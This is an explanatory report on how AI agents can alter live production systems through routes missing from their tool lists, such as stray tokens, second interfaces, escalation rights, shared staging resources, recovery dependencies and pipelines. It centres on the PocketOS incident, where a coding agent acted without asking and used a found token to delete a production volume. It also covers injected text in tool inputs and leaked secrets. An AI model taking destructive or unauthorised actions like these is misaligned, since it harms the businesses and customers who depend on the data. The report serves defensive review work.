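# Mapping and limiting the indirect routes by which AI agents can change live production systems

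## What is an indirect route to production, and why does a list of the agent's tools not show it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. Companies use agents to write code, answer support requests, clean data and maintain servers. Whoever sets up an agent usually describes what it can do by listing its tools, such as ones that read files in a certain folder, run commands or query a database.

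An agent can often change much more than a list of its tools suggests. It may come across a password, call a second interface to the same data, or write something that another program later runs. Each of these is part of a route, meaning any chain of steps by which an agent's action can change a live service, whether or not anyone intended it. A route is indirect when at least part of it runs outside the intended interface, the set of tools and connections that people deliberately gave the agent for its task.

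### Environments, tools and credentials

The production system is the live service and the data that real users depend on. Developers try out changes elsewhere first, usually on a staging copy, which runs the same software with test data so that a mistake doesn't affect anyone's booking or payment. Measures such as separate servers, databases and passwords keep the two apart. The word "staging" in a file name or an instruction doesn't itself prevent a change from reaching production.

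A tool is a function that the agent's software offers to the model, with a name, a description and a list of inputs. The model writes a request, and the software runs the function. Many tools come from connectors, which link an agent to an outside service such as a calendar or a code repository. A common standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. The operator of a service runs an MCP server, which supplies a list of tools that any agent software following the standard can call.

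Tools vary widely in what they can do. Some do one thing, such as listing open invoices, but a tool that runs shell commands, which coding agents commonly have, can start any program on the machine, including programs that send requests to services over the internet. Those services accept requests through an API (application programming interface), the set of operations that one program may ask another to perform.

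Most APIs require a credential with each request. A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that lets whoever holds it act as a given identity. The service checks the secret but normally can't tell whether the sender is the person who created it, a script, or an agent that found it in a file. The credential's scope, meaning the set of resources and operations for which it is valid, limits the damage. A token can be narrow in resources but broad in operations, or the reverse. For example, it might cover a single database but allow everything from reading a row to deleting the whole database.

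Data in a hosted service can also be reached through two interfaces. Programs use the data interface to read and write records. They use the management interface to create, configure and delete the servers, disks and backups that hold those records. Restrictions on one interface don't apply to the other. An agent with a read-only database login can still destroy every row if it obtains a management credential and deletes the disk.

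An agent often gets a credential through ambient authority, which is access that a program gets from the environment it runs in, without anyone granting it for the task. A coding agent that a developer starts on a laptop normally runs under that developer's user account. It can open the files the developer can open, including old configuration files that contain tokens, and use the logins that other programs have saved there.

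Permission is what a system's rules let an identity do directly. Authority, or effective access, is everything that identity can cause, directly or through other programs and people. For example, an agent might have no access to the customer database but be allowed to edit a script that a scheduled job runs every night with the database password. The agent can change customer records by editing the script, so it has the authority to change them without having permission. Permissions are fairly easy to list because someone wrote them down. Authority depends on how permissions, programs and stray secrets combine, and there are formal limits on how much of it anyone can work out in advance.

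### The PocketOS deletion

One well-documented example is an accident in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The AI Incident Database gives the date of the deletion as Friday 24 April.

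The founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. He identifies the agent as the one in Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway's fullest account followed on the Tuesday in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which describes what the company found and changed. The two accounts agree on the sequence of events.

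The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. Without asking, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk where Railway keeps a service's data. It found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send a single request to Railway's management interface, specifying the operation `volumeDelete` and the ID of one volume. That volume held production data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

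Railway's API handled the request as it would have handled one from a pipeline, the automation that tests, builds and deploys code after a change. Nothing looked irregular to Railway, because the request carried a valid token that allowed the operation. Crane had never given the agent a way to delete production storage, but Railway's rules let anyone with the token do so, and the agent could get the token. The agent therefore had the authority to delete the storage long before anyone noticed.

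Abdelwahab explains that a person has to confirm when deleting a volume through Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services. Railway then waits 48 hours before removing the volume, so the customer can change their mind. The API removed it at once. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that the agent had called an old endpoint without the company's "Delayed delete" logic (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The missing delay can also lead to data loss when no AI is involved. On 13 April a customer trying to fix a conflict between two volumes had used the same API call on the wrong one and lost production data, according to the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026).

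The API call also seemed to delete the backups. It set off a cascading delete, in which removing one item also removes the items that depend on it, and the volume's backups vanished from the dashboard. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored from it, and on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment processor, kept billing some newer clients who were missing from the restored database.

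Railway recovered the data. Cooper said his team restored it within 30 minutes of contacting Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a later post by Crane, dated 27 April, confirming the recovery. But when Crane wrote his first post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

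### Where Crane and Railway differ

The two accounts part over the token, over what a customer could have known about it, and over the backups.

Crane created the token for one purpose, to add and remove custom web domains through Railway's command-line program. Cooper described it as a token with full permissions. Both can be true, since a token's purpose exists only in the mind of the person who creates it, unless the scope enforces it. Crane goes further and claims that Railway's tokens have no scopes by operation, environment or resource, so that every one of them is "effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited control. On environments and resources he is wrong. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, from broadest to narrowest, and Railway's *Public API*, in a copy from June 2026, has a matching table with suggested uses:

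| Credential | What it reaches | Railway's suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all its workspaces | Personal scripts, local development |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Team pipelines, shared automation |
| Project token | One environment within one project | Deployments, automation for a single service |
| OAuth | Whatever the user grants on a consent screen | Outside applications acting for a user |

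PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest of the four types. Railway's *Scopes and user consent* says that with OAuth, the standard behind "log in with" buttons, the user chooses which workspaces or projects an application may reach, and the application gets no more access than the user's own role allows.

Crane has a point about operations, however. The tokens in the first three rows of the table differ in which resources they cover, and none is limited to domains. Around January 2026, in the thread *Generating tokens for PR deployments*, a Railway employee advised a customer to use an account-level token for temporary test environments, because a project token covers only a single environment. The employee added, "We do not offer more granular permissioning." A project token confined to staging would have kept the agent away from the production volume, but one for production,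 where a company's customer-facing domains usually are, might not have. Railway also recommends its broadest token for local development, even though coding agents tend to run on developers' own machines.

The information Crane needed was public before the accident. In August 2025, Railway's *Public API Reference* already stated that a token tied to a personal account reached all of that account's resources, and that a project token worked for one environment only. Crane complains that nothing warned him when he created the token, and says he would never have stored it had he known how much it could reach. Abdelwahab largely agrees: the right scope existed, but the process did not make clear which one to pick, and the easiest path gave more access than the work needed. Even Cooper, the head of the hosting company, seems to have been surprised. Crane quotes his first public reply as "That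 1000% shouldn't be possible." If Cooper did not have this route in mind, a customer could hardly be expected to spot it from a reference page.

Crane cited Railway's documentation, which says that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and concluded that a copy deleted along with the original is not a backup. Abdelwahab answers that the cascade made the backups *look* unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer sets any up. The recovery confirms that usable data survived, but neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specifies which copy the engineers used. Crane was right about his own situation, though, because nothing he could see or operate would have restored the last three months of data. A customer planning for such a loss should count only the copies they can restore themselves.

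### The agent's "confession"

Much of the publicity came from the agent's answer when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. It wrote a long admission that it had guessed, had not checked whether the volume belonged only to staging, and had broken every principle it was given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record".

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted as it did. A language model answers questions about its past behaviour as it answers any others, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. If the conversation contains a set of rules and an angry question about a disaster, the agent is likely to produce a fluent apology that cites those rules, whatever caused the original action. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, for which Crane went through his files on camera, makes the same objection and recommends session logs over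 narratives that an agent writes afterwards. (ServiceNow sells software for supervising agents, so it has an interest in its wider diagnosis, but the objection does not depend on that diagnosis.) Its interviewer also asked Crane whether the explanation came from the original session or from a new one, which could only have interpreted the log as any outside reader could.

Parts of the text can be checked. The project rules did exist, and Crane showed the file, including the instruction never to guess. The system rule that the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in *git*, the program that tracks versions of code, so it may not cover deleting a storage volume. Only the text itself supports the claim that the agent believed the volume was a staging volume. That claim may be correct, but a defender who relies on it will conclude that the remedy is a better-informed agent. The token, the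 API call and the missing delay were part of the setup, and they would have been just as dangerous if the agent had made the request for a different reason.

### What Railway changed

Railway fixed the API first, announcing in *Changelog #0288* that volume deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours, as deletions in the dashboard already did. In a reply to sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the company confirmed that both paths now have the same grace period. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups themselves, and Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose a token's scope.

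These changes made the deletion reversible but did not by themselves close the route. An agent that finds an account token can still ask Railway to delete a production volume, and someone then has two days to notice. Narrower tokens seem to have arrived more slowly. In August 2026, a community member answering in *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations* reported that a project token was not enough to change certain service settings, and that the narrowest token that worked covered the whole workspace. This is one user's experience, not company policy, but it shows how people end up holding broad tokens for good reasons. When the narrow token fails, they use a broad one to get the job done and then leave it in a file.

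Abdelwahab also recommends that customers use Railway's own MCP server. Users log in through the browser and choose which workspaces and projects to share, and the tokens are short-lived and not stored on disk. This is safer than keeping a permanent account token in a text file. Abdelwahab adds that because the server offers a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That can be true only of requests that pass through the server. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the API, and an agent with a carefully limited connector can do the same if it also has a shell and access to an old token.

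### What a review of the tool list would have shown

Suppose a careful colleague had reviewed the agent's tools before the accident. For a coding agent of this kind, the list would typically have included reading files, editing files and running shell commands. The table lists the steps of the deletion in order.

| Step | Would the tool list have shown it? | Where the reviewer would have had to look |
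|---|---|---|
| The agent opens files unrelated to its task | Yes, though not how many it can open | The user account the agent runs under |
| One file contains a Railway token | No | The files themselves |
| The token is valid for the whole account, production included | No | Railway's token settings and documentation |
| The agent sends a request to Railway's API | In part: a shell makes it possible, but the list does not name Railway | The network connections that the machine allows |
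| The API deletes the volume at once | No | The behaviour of that API call, which differed from the dashboard's |
| The backups disappear along with the volume | No | Railway's documentation on volumes |

The reviewer might also have relied on controls attached to the tools. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop shell commands which might alter or destroy production environments, but nothing stopped this command. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it covered the recovery, so it remains unclear whether the guardrail was on and failed to recognise the request, or was never active. Recognising it would have required information that the command did not contain, because a volume's identifier is a string of letters and digits that does not indicate whether a business depends on the volume's contents.

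If an agent's tool list includes a shell, a reviewer can infer that the agent can in principle do anything the machine can do. A reviewer who assumes the worst about every shell will never underestimate an agent's access. But that assumption doesn't help the reviewer distinguish a laptop with an account token in a forgotten file from one with no production credentials, or decide what to remove from the first to reduce the risk. The laptops differ in their files, the token's scope and the host's API, while the tool list is identical for both.

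## By which routes can an agent change production data itself?

The access that a tool list leaves out comes from a fairly small number of places. When the agent performs the final act itself, its route usually runs through one of six things: a tool that does more than its name says, a second interface to the same data, a credential within reach, a right to change rights, a resource that staging and production share, or something that recovery depends on. (An agent can also write something that another process later runs, but then the other process makes the change.)

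In most permission reviews, the reviewer picks an identity or a resource and looks up the access rules that apply to it. With Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer, for example, the reviewer specifies an identity, a type of access or a resource, and the tool returns the matching role bindings. A role binding is a rule that gives an identity a role, meaning a bundle of permissions, on some resource. This works well for finding out who may delete a particular virtual machine, but it shows only permissions, and an agent's authority can be much wider. Such a review misses each of the six classes for a different reason.

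### Tools that do more than their names say

Suppose an operator connects an agent to the production database through a query tool set to "read-only". The tool forwards the agent's queries under a database login, and the database runs any query that login permits. If the login can write and only the tool enforces the read-only setting, the agent can change data with any write query the tool fails to block.

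Researchers have found this weakness in at least two tools for PostgreSQL databases. In August 2025 Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a monitoring company, examined an MCP server that ran each query in a read-only transaction, within which PostgreSQL blocks writes. The restriction applied to the transaction but not to the database login, so it could not guarantee that the agent would only read. Its developers had already archived the server, but people were still downloading it about 20,000 times a week from NPM, a public registry of software packages.

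The other tool comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud hosting business. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin from September, the tool compared queries with a list of forbidden inputs, and the list was incomplete. Someone who planted text in material that the tool processed could therefore modify data despite the read-only scope. In a related bulletin, AWS (2026) disclosed that planted text could even reach the machine running the database, if the tool's login was powerful enough. AWS corrected both faults in version 1.1.7. It still describes a login with minimal privileges as the strongest control, because then "the database itself enforces the boundary regardless of what SQL reaches it". (SQL is the language of database queries.)

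Labels on tools are weaker still. An MCP server can annotate its tools, for example with `readOnlyHint` for a tool that changes nothing and `destructiveHint` for one that may delete things. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) stresses in a March post that all of these annotations are hints. A server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files with it. A tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive, although client programs differ in how strictly they apply that default. Clients may skip the confirmation step for a tool that a trusted server has marked as read-only. A wrong label can therefore be worse than a missing one, because it can remove the step at which a person might have caught the mistake.

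#### The confused deputy

Some tools are dangerous even when they work as intended, because they act with more permissions than their callers have. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem following an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records. One day a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

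The customer had no permission to write to that file, and the compiler had it only so that it could record its statistics. The compiler was acting on authority from two sources, and it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one applied to a given write.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any file name in SYSX, but some customers might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that wasn't the only sensitive file, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody added the licence, and noticing the error would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Tymshare then let the compiler choose explicitly between its two authorities, but other programs soon needed more than two.

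Hardy's answer is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write the debugging output using only that capability. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capability systems and access control systems are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

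An agent can change production data by calling a function stored in the database. Cockroach Labs, which makes the database CockroachDB, explains that a caller normally needs privileges on everything the function touches. But a function marked `SECURITY DEFINER` runs with the privileges of its owner. An agent allowed to call such a function can therefore change tables on which it has no rights, to the extent that the function's code allows.

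When many people share an agent, the agent itself becomes the confused deputy. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company assistant that works under enterprise credentials. An employee without access to a repository can ask the assistant to fetch its code. If the credentials also allow writing, the employee can also ask the assistant to make changes.

A permission review would record that the agent may use the query tool, or that the employee may use the assistant. It would list the more privileged identity separately, with nothing linking the two entries. The reviewer has to ask which identity the tool uses to reach the data, and what that identity could do if the tool forwarded every request unchecked.

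### A second interface to the same data

Here the agent has narrow rights on the interface people had in mind, but wider rights on another that reaches the same data. This could be the management interface, but there are usually others. A storage service may let the agent change the files that hold a table's rows. Staff may correct records through an admin console with its own login and rules. Old versions of an API can stay in service after newer ones gain safeguards, as happened at Railway.

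AWS's Lake Formation, for example, controls access to large collections of data stored as files in Amazon's storage service, S3. A catalogue presents the files as tables, and a company grants rights to read or change each table. AWS's *Underlying data access control* notes that these permissions don't prevent anyone from reaching the files through S3's own API or console if another rule allows it.

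An agent might have read-only permission on a bookings table, while its identity also has an older S3 rule. The rule was added so the agent could upload reports, but it also covers the folder that holds the table's files. If the agent replaces a file in that folder, the next person to query the table gets altered bookings, while the table's permissions still correctly list the agent as read-only.

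In June 2026, AWS introduced an option that uses one set of permissions for both SQL queries and direct file access (AWS, 2026). Under this option, `SELECT`, the right to read a table, also gives read access to its files, and `SUPER` gives read and write access. Reviewers have fewer places to look, though they still need to check any separate S3 rules. A grant that used to cover only queries can now cover files too, so old notes on what each right means may be out of date.

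The second interface can also bypass the usual records. Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across a group of machines. Requests normally go through a central server, which applies the access rules and keeps an audit log. But each machine also runs a service called the kubelet, which has its own API and can execute commands in the programs on that machine. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes a right, `get` on `nodes/proxy`, that gives access to this API and bypasses the audit log. The maintainers now warn explicitly that this right is not read-only, although its name suggests it is.

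A reviewer who relies only on Policy Analyzer will miss some access, because the tool covers only the allow policies in Google's main access system. Google Cloud's list of what the tool leaves out includes Cloud Storage's own access lists and the access rules inside Kubernetes clusters. It also ignores deny policies, so it can report a permission that another rule blocks.

It helps to start from the data instead of the agent, by asking which interfaces would let anyone change these files or rows and whose rules each interface checks.

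### Credentials within reach

An agent with almost no rights of its own may run somewhere that lets it use other people's rights. The PocketOS token was in a file. Secrets also turn up in environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts) and in logs, such as when a failed pipeline run prints an API key in an error message. Sometimes the agent doesn't need to find a secret, because a developer's saved login still works. A cloud machine can also have an identity attached, which lets any program on the machine request temporary credentials.

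When an agent's own identity lacks permission for an action, the agent can send the request with a credential that has permission, and the service carries it out under the name of the credential's owner. The agent may be trying to finish its task or following instructions that someone hid in a document.

Goel tested how readily this happens in a small experiment with GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. The agent had five tools, including a shell and a tool for sending web requests. In one scenario, its environment variables contained secrets, and in all ten runs the secrets ended up in its output, logs or network requests. When Goel removed the secrets from the environment and repeated the ten runs, none leaked and the agent still completed every task. In another scenario, which required only reading and writing files, the agent used the shell anyway in four of ten runs.

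Goel cautions that these rates apply only to this setup, with one model and artificial tasks. The experiment also measured exposed secrets, not damaged databases. The comparison is still informative because only the environment changed, not the model or the task. The agent didn't need the secrets, since it did the work just as well without them.

Some platforms issue credentials by default. Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods, and these programs call the cluster's API under an identity called a service account. Unless someone turns the feature off, Kubernetes places a token for such an account inside each pod, whether or not the program needs it. Kubernetes also stores passwords and keys in objects called Secrets. The right to `list` Secrets is another right with a misleading name, because it lets the holder read their contents as well as see which ones exist.

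A review of the agent's identity misses all this, because the records list the token under its owner. The records are even less useful when several agents share one secret. Microsoft reports that teams often can't say clearly whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mixture of both, and that they tend to discover this during an incident. A better starting point is to assume that a stranger has taken over the agent's process and to list the people and programs the stranger could now act as.

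### Rights to change rights

An agent without access to production data may still be able to gain it. It might edit the policy that excludes it, take on a different role, or start a program that runs under an identity with more permissions. Changing the data then takes two steps. The first changes only access, and the second is an ordinary request that the rules now allow.

Starting a program is the least obvious of these routes. Many AWS services need a role to act on a customer's behalf. AWS explains that someone passes the role to the service during setup, and the service assumes it later. Passing a role requires a permission called `iam:PassRole`. AWS warns that if a policy grants this permission with a wildcard instead of naming particular roles, the holder can pass any role in the account. Datadog therefore flags configurations that combine the wildcard with an equally unrestricted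 right to launch virtual machines. Someone with both rights can launch a machine with any role attached, including one far stronger than their own, and any program they run on it has that role's permissions. Both rights are common in infrastructure work, and neither directly grants access to data.

Kubernetes has many such rights. The table lists some of them, with what each appears to allow and what else it allows. A namespace is a named section of a cluster that teams use to keep projects apart.

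| Right | What it appears to allow | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Create workloads in a namespace | Running a program | The access of any service account in that namespace, and the Secrets and storage that a pod there can mount |
| `escalate` | Editing roles | Creating roles with more rights than the editor has |
| `bind` | Assigning existing roles | Assigning roles whose rights the assigner lacks |
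| `impersonate` | Acting as another user | All of that user's rights |
| Create service account tokens | Issuing a token | Acting as an existing service account |
| Patch a namespace | Changing its labels | Looser security or network rules, where those rules depend on labels |

The maintainers also recommend impersonation as a safety measure. An administrator can work from a weak account and impersonate a strong one only when necessary, which helps to prevent accidental changes because the extra step makes people stop and think. An agent looking for a way around an error message may treat that step as just another command, so the arrangement could do much less to protect a cluster from an agent running under the administrator's account than from the administrator's own mistakes.

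Cloud providers' review tools can find some of these routes. Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer has an option that finds anyone who can impersonate the service accounts in its results. The option is available only through the API and the command line, and it is off by default. Google's reference for the command calls it "a very expensive operation" because it triggers many further queries. Even with the option on, the analysis omits the right to edit a service account's own policy, according to an article on DZone, a site for software developers. Someone with that right can't act as the account directly, but they can grant themselves a permission that lets them. The right is also missing from the six permissions that Google lists for this analysis.

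An ordinary review usually lists the right itself, such as "create workloads", but doesn't explain its consequence. The reviewer needs to know whether each right lets the agent alter a policy, take on another identity, or choose the identity under which something runs. If it does, the agent's access includes everything that the other identity can do, and the reviewer has to check that identity's rights in the same way.

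### Resources that staging and production share

The agent in this class has rights only in staging and uses them only there, but its actions change production because the two environments share a component. For instance, staging might send messages through the company's real email account, so a test of the cancellation notice reaches actual customers. Or staging and production might keep uploaded files in the same storage folder, so an agent that clears out the test files also deletes the real ones.

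Teams often use namespaces to separate staging from production in a cluster, but some run both in the same namespace. Kubernetes guidance is to treat boundaries inside a namespace as weak. Anyone who can start a program in a namespace can run it under any of that namespace's service accounts, so an agent with that right can use the production accounts even if it is meant only for staging. Separate namespaces are safer, but their programs may still run on the same machines. The right to create any type of storage volume can give an agent access to the host machine's file system, including the data of other containers on that machine.

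Staging and production sometimes share only capacity. The maintainers warn that a user who may create objects in a cluster can create enough of them, or large enough ones, to exhaust the memory of the cluster's central database. An agent caught in a loop could do this from a staging namespace without any permissions in production. The production data would survive, but the service that depends on the cluster might go down.

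A table's name is also poor evidence of which data it points to, because tables with different names can use the same files. In Lake Formation, a table is a catalogue entry that points to a location in S3, so a table called "bookings_test" can point to the production files. AWS has a permission that limits where a user's new tables may point, but it applies only to locations that someone has registered with the service. In AWS's example, a user creates a table over a folder of human resources plans without any grant for that folder, because nobody had registered it. Creating the table doesn't by itself give the user access to the files.

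These permissions look safe in a review because every entry contains the word "staging". If nobody can say with confidence what would stop working for customers after someone deleted all of staging or filled up its storage, staging and production probably share something.

### What recovery depends on

Every production system relies on resources that nobody uses on a normal day, and an agent may damage them without touching the database. These resources include backups, snapshots (copies of a disk at one moment), the retention settings that determine how long to keep each copy, and the keys that decrypt the data.

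Deleting a backup is easy to overlook because the service keeps running as before. If an agent deletes old snapshots to save money, the loss matters only when something else destroys the original data. A change to retention settings is even easier to overlook. If the agent shortens the retention period from 90 days to 7, the backup system automatically deletes the older copies on its next run. The log records one change to a setting, which looks much less alarming than a series of deletions.

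If a company encrypts its database and backups with the same key, an agent with permission to delete that key can destroy both, even without permission to open either. AWS warns that deleting a key in its Key Management Service (KMS) is irreversible. Apart from a few special types of key, whatever the key encrypted becomes unrecoverable. The encrypted files stay in place, so counting the backups would not reveal the loss.

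AWS (2015) introduced key deletion with a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, chosen by the customer, before a key is deleted. According to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, the customer can cancel at any point before the period ends, but the delay helps only if someone notices the scheduled deletion in time.

Errors may not appear during the waiting period before a KMS key is deleted. A KMS key often encrypts a data key, which in turn encrypts the data. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that when the KMS key becomes unusable, the data is not affected until something needs the KMS key again. A database that decrypted its data key at start-up could therefore run normally until its next restart, then fail. A week is long enough to expose the problem on a server that restarts every night, but even 30 days may pass without an error if the data is in an archive that someone opens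 once a year. AWS adds that with public and private key pairs, people can keep encrypting new data with the public key after the private key is gone. They get no warning, and nobody will ever be able to decrypt that data.

Customers can lose a key through expiry as well as deletion. They can import key material from outside AWS and give it an expiry date, after which the key stops working. An agent that sets the wrong date can therefore cause a later failure without any further action.

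Reviewers tend to miss this class because they ask who can change the database, while the relevant rights are over storage, backup schedules and key management, which another team often looks after. A reviewer can find these rights by working through a restore on paper, listing what the team would need to bring the live database back if it disappeared now, then checking which of those things the agent could delete, shorten or allow to expire.

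### How the classes combine

Real routes often pass through several classes. At PocketOS, a credential within the agent's reach gave access to the management interface, and the request made there also removed the backups from the customer's view. Microsoft similarly warns that when an agent connects to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, each connection can look low-risk when reviewed alone, while the combination allows actions that nobody authorised as a whole. A reviewer who finds one of the routes below should therefore ask all six questions again from wherever it leads.

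| Class | What the agent holds | How production changes | What an ordinary permission review shows | Question that uncovers the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that does more than its name says | A tool with an unenforced limit or a stronger identity than its caller's | The tool forwards a request, and the database obeys the tool's login | The right to use the tool | Which identity reaches the data, and what could it do if the tool checked nothing? |
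| Second interface | Narrow rights on one interface, wider rights on another | The agent alters or deletes the data through the other interface | The rules of one interface | Through which interfaces could anyone change this data? |
| Credentials within reach | Access to a place that contains secrets or open sessions | The agent sends a valid request as someone else | The agent's own rights, with the credential listed under its owner | As whom could a stranger act from inside this process? |
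| Rights to change rights | Control over policies, roles or the identity of new programs | The agent gains access, then makes an ordinary request | The right, without its consequence | Can any of these rights alter a policy or supply another identity? |
| Shared resources | Rights in staging only | The agent changes or exhausts something that production also uses | Entries marked "staging" | What would customers lose if staging disappeared or filled up? |
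| What recovery depends on | Rights over backups, retention settings or keys | Data becomes unreadable, or a later loss becomes permanent | No right to change the database | What would a restore need, and which of those things can the agent remove? |

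## How can something an agent writes change production when another process runs it?

An agent can change production even if it has no production credential and no way to get one. It writes a script, a setting or a message, and a process with more access later acts on it. That process is most often a pipeline, since companies build pipelines to carry changes from a repository to production.

### One code change from commit to production

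Suppose a coding agent works for a car rental company. It can write to the company's code repository but has no login for the production servers or database. A developer asks it to correct how the software rounds prices. The agent edits a file and saves the edit as a commit, which is a snapshot of the repository's files. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the commit into the main version of the code.

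The pipeline then processes the change. On GitHub, a widely used host for code repositories, a company describes its pipeline in workflow files stored alongside the code in the repository. A workflow has a trigger, such as a new pull request or a merge, and one or more jobs, each a list of steps. A machine called a runner carries out the steps. The table shows how the change moves through the pipeline and into the live service.

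| Stage | Whose identity acts | Credentials usually present | What determines the commands that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | The agent, or the developer whose login it uses | Write access to the repository | The agent's choices and tools |
| Trigger | The hosting service | None yet, but the type of event affects which ones the jobs receive | The trigger rules in the workflow file |
| Test and build | The job | A temporary repository token and any secrets the workflow uses | The workflow file, plus every script, test and settings file its commands load |
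| Storing the result | The job that publishes it | A login for the package store | The publishing steps, which store whatever the build produced |
| Deployment | The deployment job | A key or role for the production cloud account | The deployment workflow, infrastructure definitions and settings |
| Normal running | The live service | The production database login | The new code and its configuration |

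In the last row, the agent's rounding code runs inside the live service after deployment and can change any record that the service's database login has write access to. If the code is wrong, the service writes wrong prices to real bookings, even if every part of the pipeline worked as intended.

The agent's code may also run with considerable access before anyone has read it. Many pipelines test a pull request as soon as it opens, and the tests are programs from the repository. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, a workflow triggered by a pull request from a fork (a separate copy of the repository) normally gets read-only permissions and no secrets. A pull request from a branch inside the repository can expose secrets and a token with write access. A company's own coding agent often works on an internal branch, so its unreviewed code may have access to both.

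GitHub treats anyone who can write to a repository as having the same access as a job's token, because they can obtain the token by creating or changing a workflow file. The token covers one repository and expires when the job ends. Other secrets may give much broader access, and an older edition of GitHub's security guidance warned that everyone with write access to a repository could read all the secrets configured in it. Goel uses the term "privilege amplification" for cases where an agent runs in a tightly restricted container but triggers workflows that run with production credentials and the right to deploy.

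A build normally produces an artefact, a packaged program that the deployment job installs. Anything that alters the artefact before it is installed changes production, even though the source code still looks correct. *Characterizing Build Compromises Through Vulnerability Disclosure Analysis* (2025) argues that security controls concentrate on the repository before the build and on scanning the artefact afterwards, leaving the build itself largely unexamined. Jobs can also interfere with one another. In an example from GitHub's *Secure use*, one job writes files to a shared directory and a later job picks them up. Caches, which keep downloaded or partly built files to save time, can have the same effect, so Y-Security's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends turning off all caching in workflows that release software.

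### Which files control the pipeline

Security specialists call the misuse of this route poisoned pipeline execution. It is fourth in the 2022 *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks* from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. (CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment, is the usual industry name for pipelines.) Palo Alto Networks' 2023 edition of the list describes someone who can write to a repository but has no access to the build machines. That person changes a file, and the pipeline runs the new commands under its own identity.

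The direct form changes the workflow file. The indirect form changes something the workflow loads, such as a build script, a test or the settings of a code checker. In the public form, an outsider makes the change through a pull request to an open project. MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists the same three forms. Both sources describe attacks, but a mistake can reach production the same way. An agent might edit a test script to empty the database before each run, unaware that one job runs the script with the production database's address.

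Protecting only the workflow file does not prevent the indirect form. In one of Palo Alto Networks' examples, the pipeline always takes its definition from the protected main branch, but the build step has cloud credentials and runs build instructions from the proposed change. Someone proposing a change can therefore use those credentials without altering the protected file.

In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) measured how often the files that a workflow reads change while the workflow file itself stays the same. For each of 20 public repositories, Hossen identified the file that a reviewer would approve, usually a workflow, and the other repository files that its run would read. Of 5,251 commits, all from ordinary development, 542 changed at least one of these files, and 296 of those commits (55 per cent) left the approved file unchanged.

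Three repositories account for 203 of the 296 commits, and without the largest contributor the share falls to 44 per cent. Hossen also selected repositories whose workflows load other files, so the figure can't be generalised to all pipelines. It still shows that a rule covering only the workflow file can miss a large part of what changes a deployment.

Working out which files belong in the set is hard. Hossen drafted 30 lists and checked them by hand. Only 8 needed no correction, and the audit couldn't complete another 7. Coding agents don't produce the list reliably either. In 16 runs on the same deployment, two agents produced five different sets between them, and two runs left out every file that described the infrastructure.

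### The write-then-read rule

The pipeline is one example of a general rule that anyone who can write what a privileged process reads has some of that process's authority. How much depends on what the process does with the text. If it runs the text as code, the writer can do almost anything the process can. If it treats the text as settings, the writer can do whatever the settings allow. If it treats the text as data, the writer can cause only the effects that changing the values can produce.

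An agent that can edit a nightly job's script, as in the earlier customer-database example, can use the job's database login. If it can edit only the job's list of email recipients, it can send messages to the wrong people, but the records are safe. A file's type doesn't reliably show how much an agent can do by editing it, because some settings files can load programs. Palo Alto Networks notes that the settings of code checkers often load programs.

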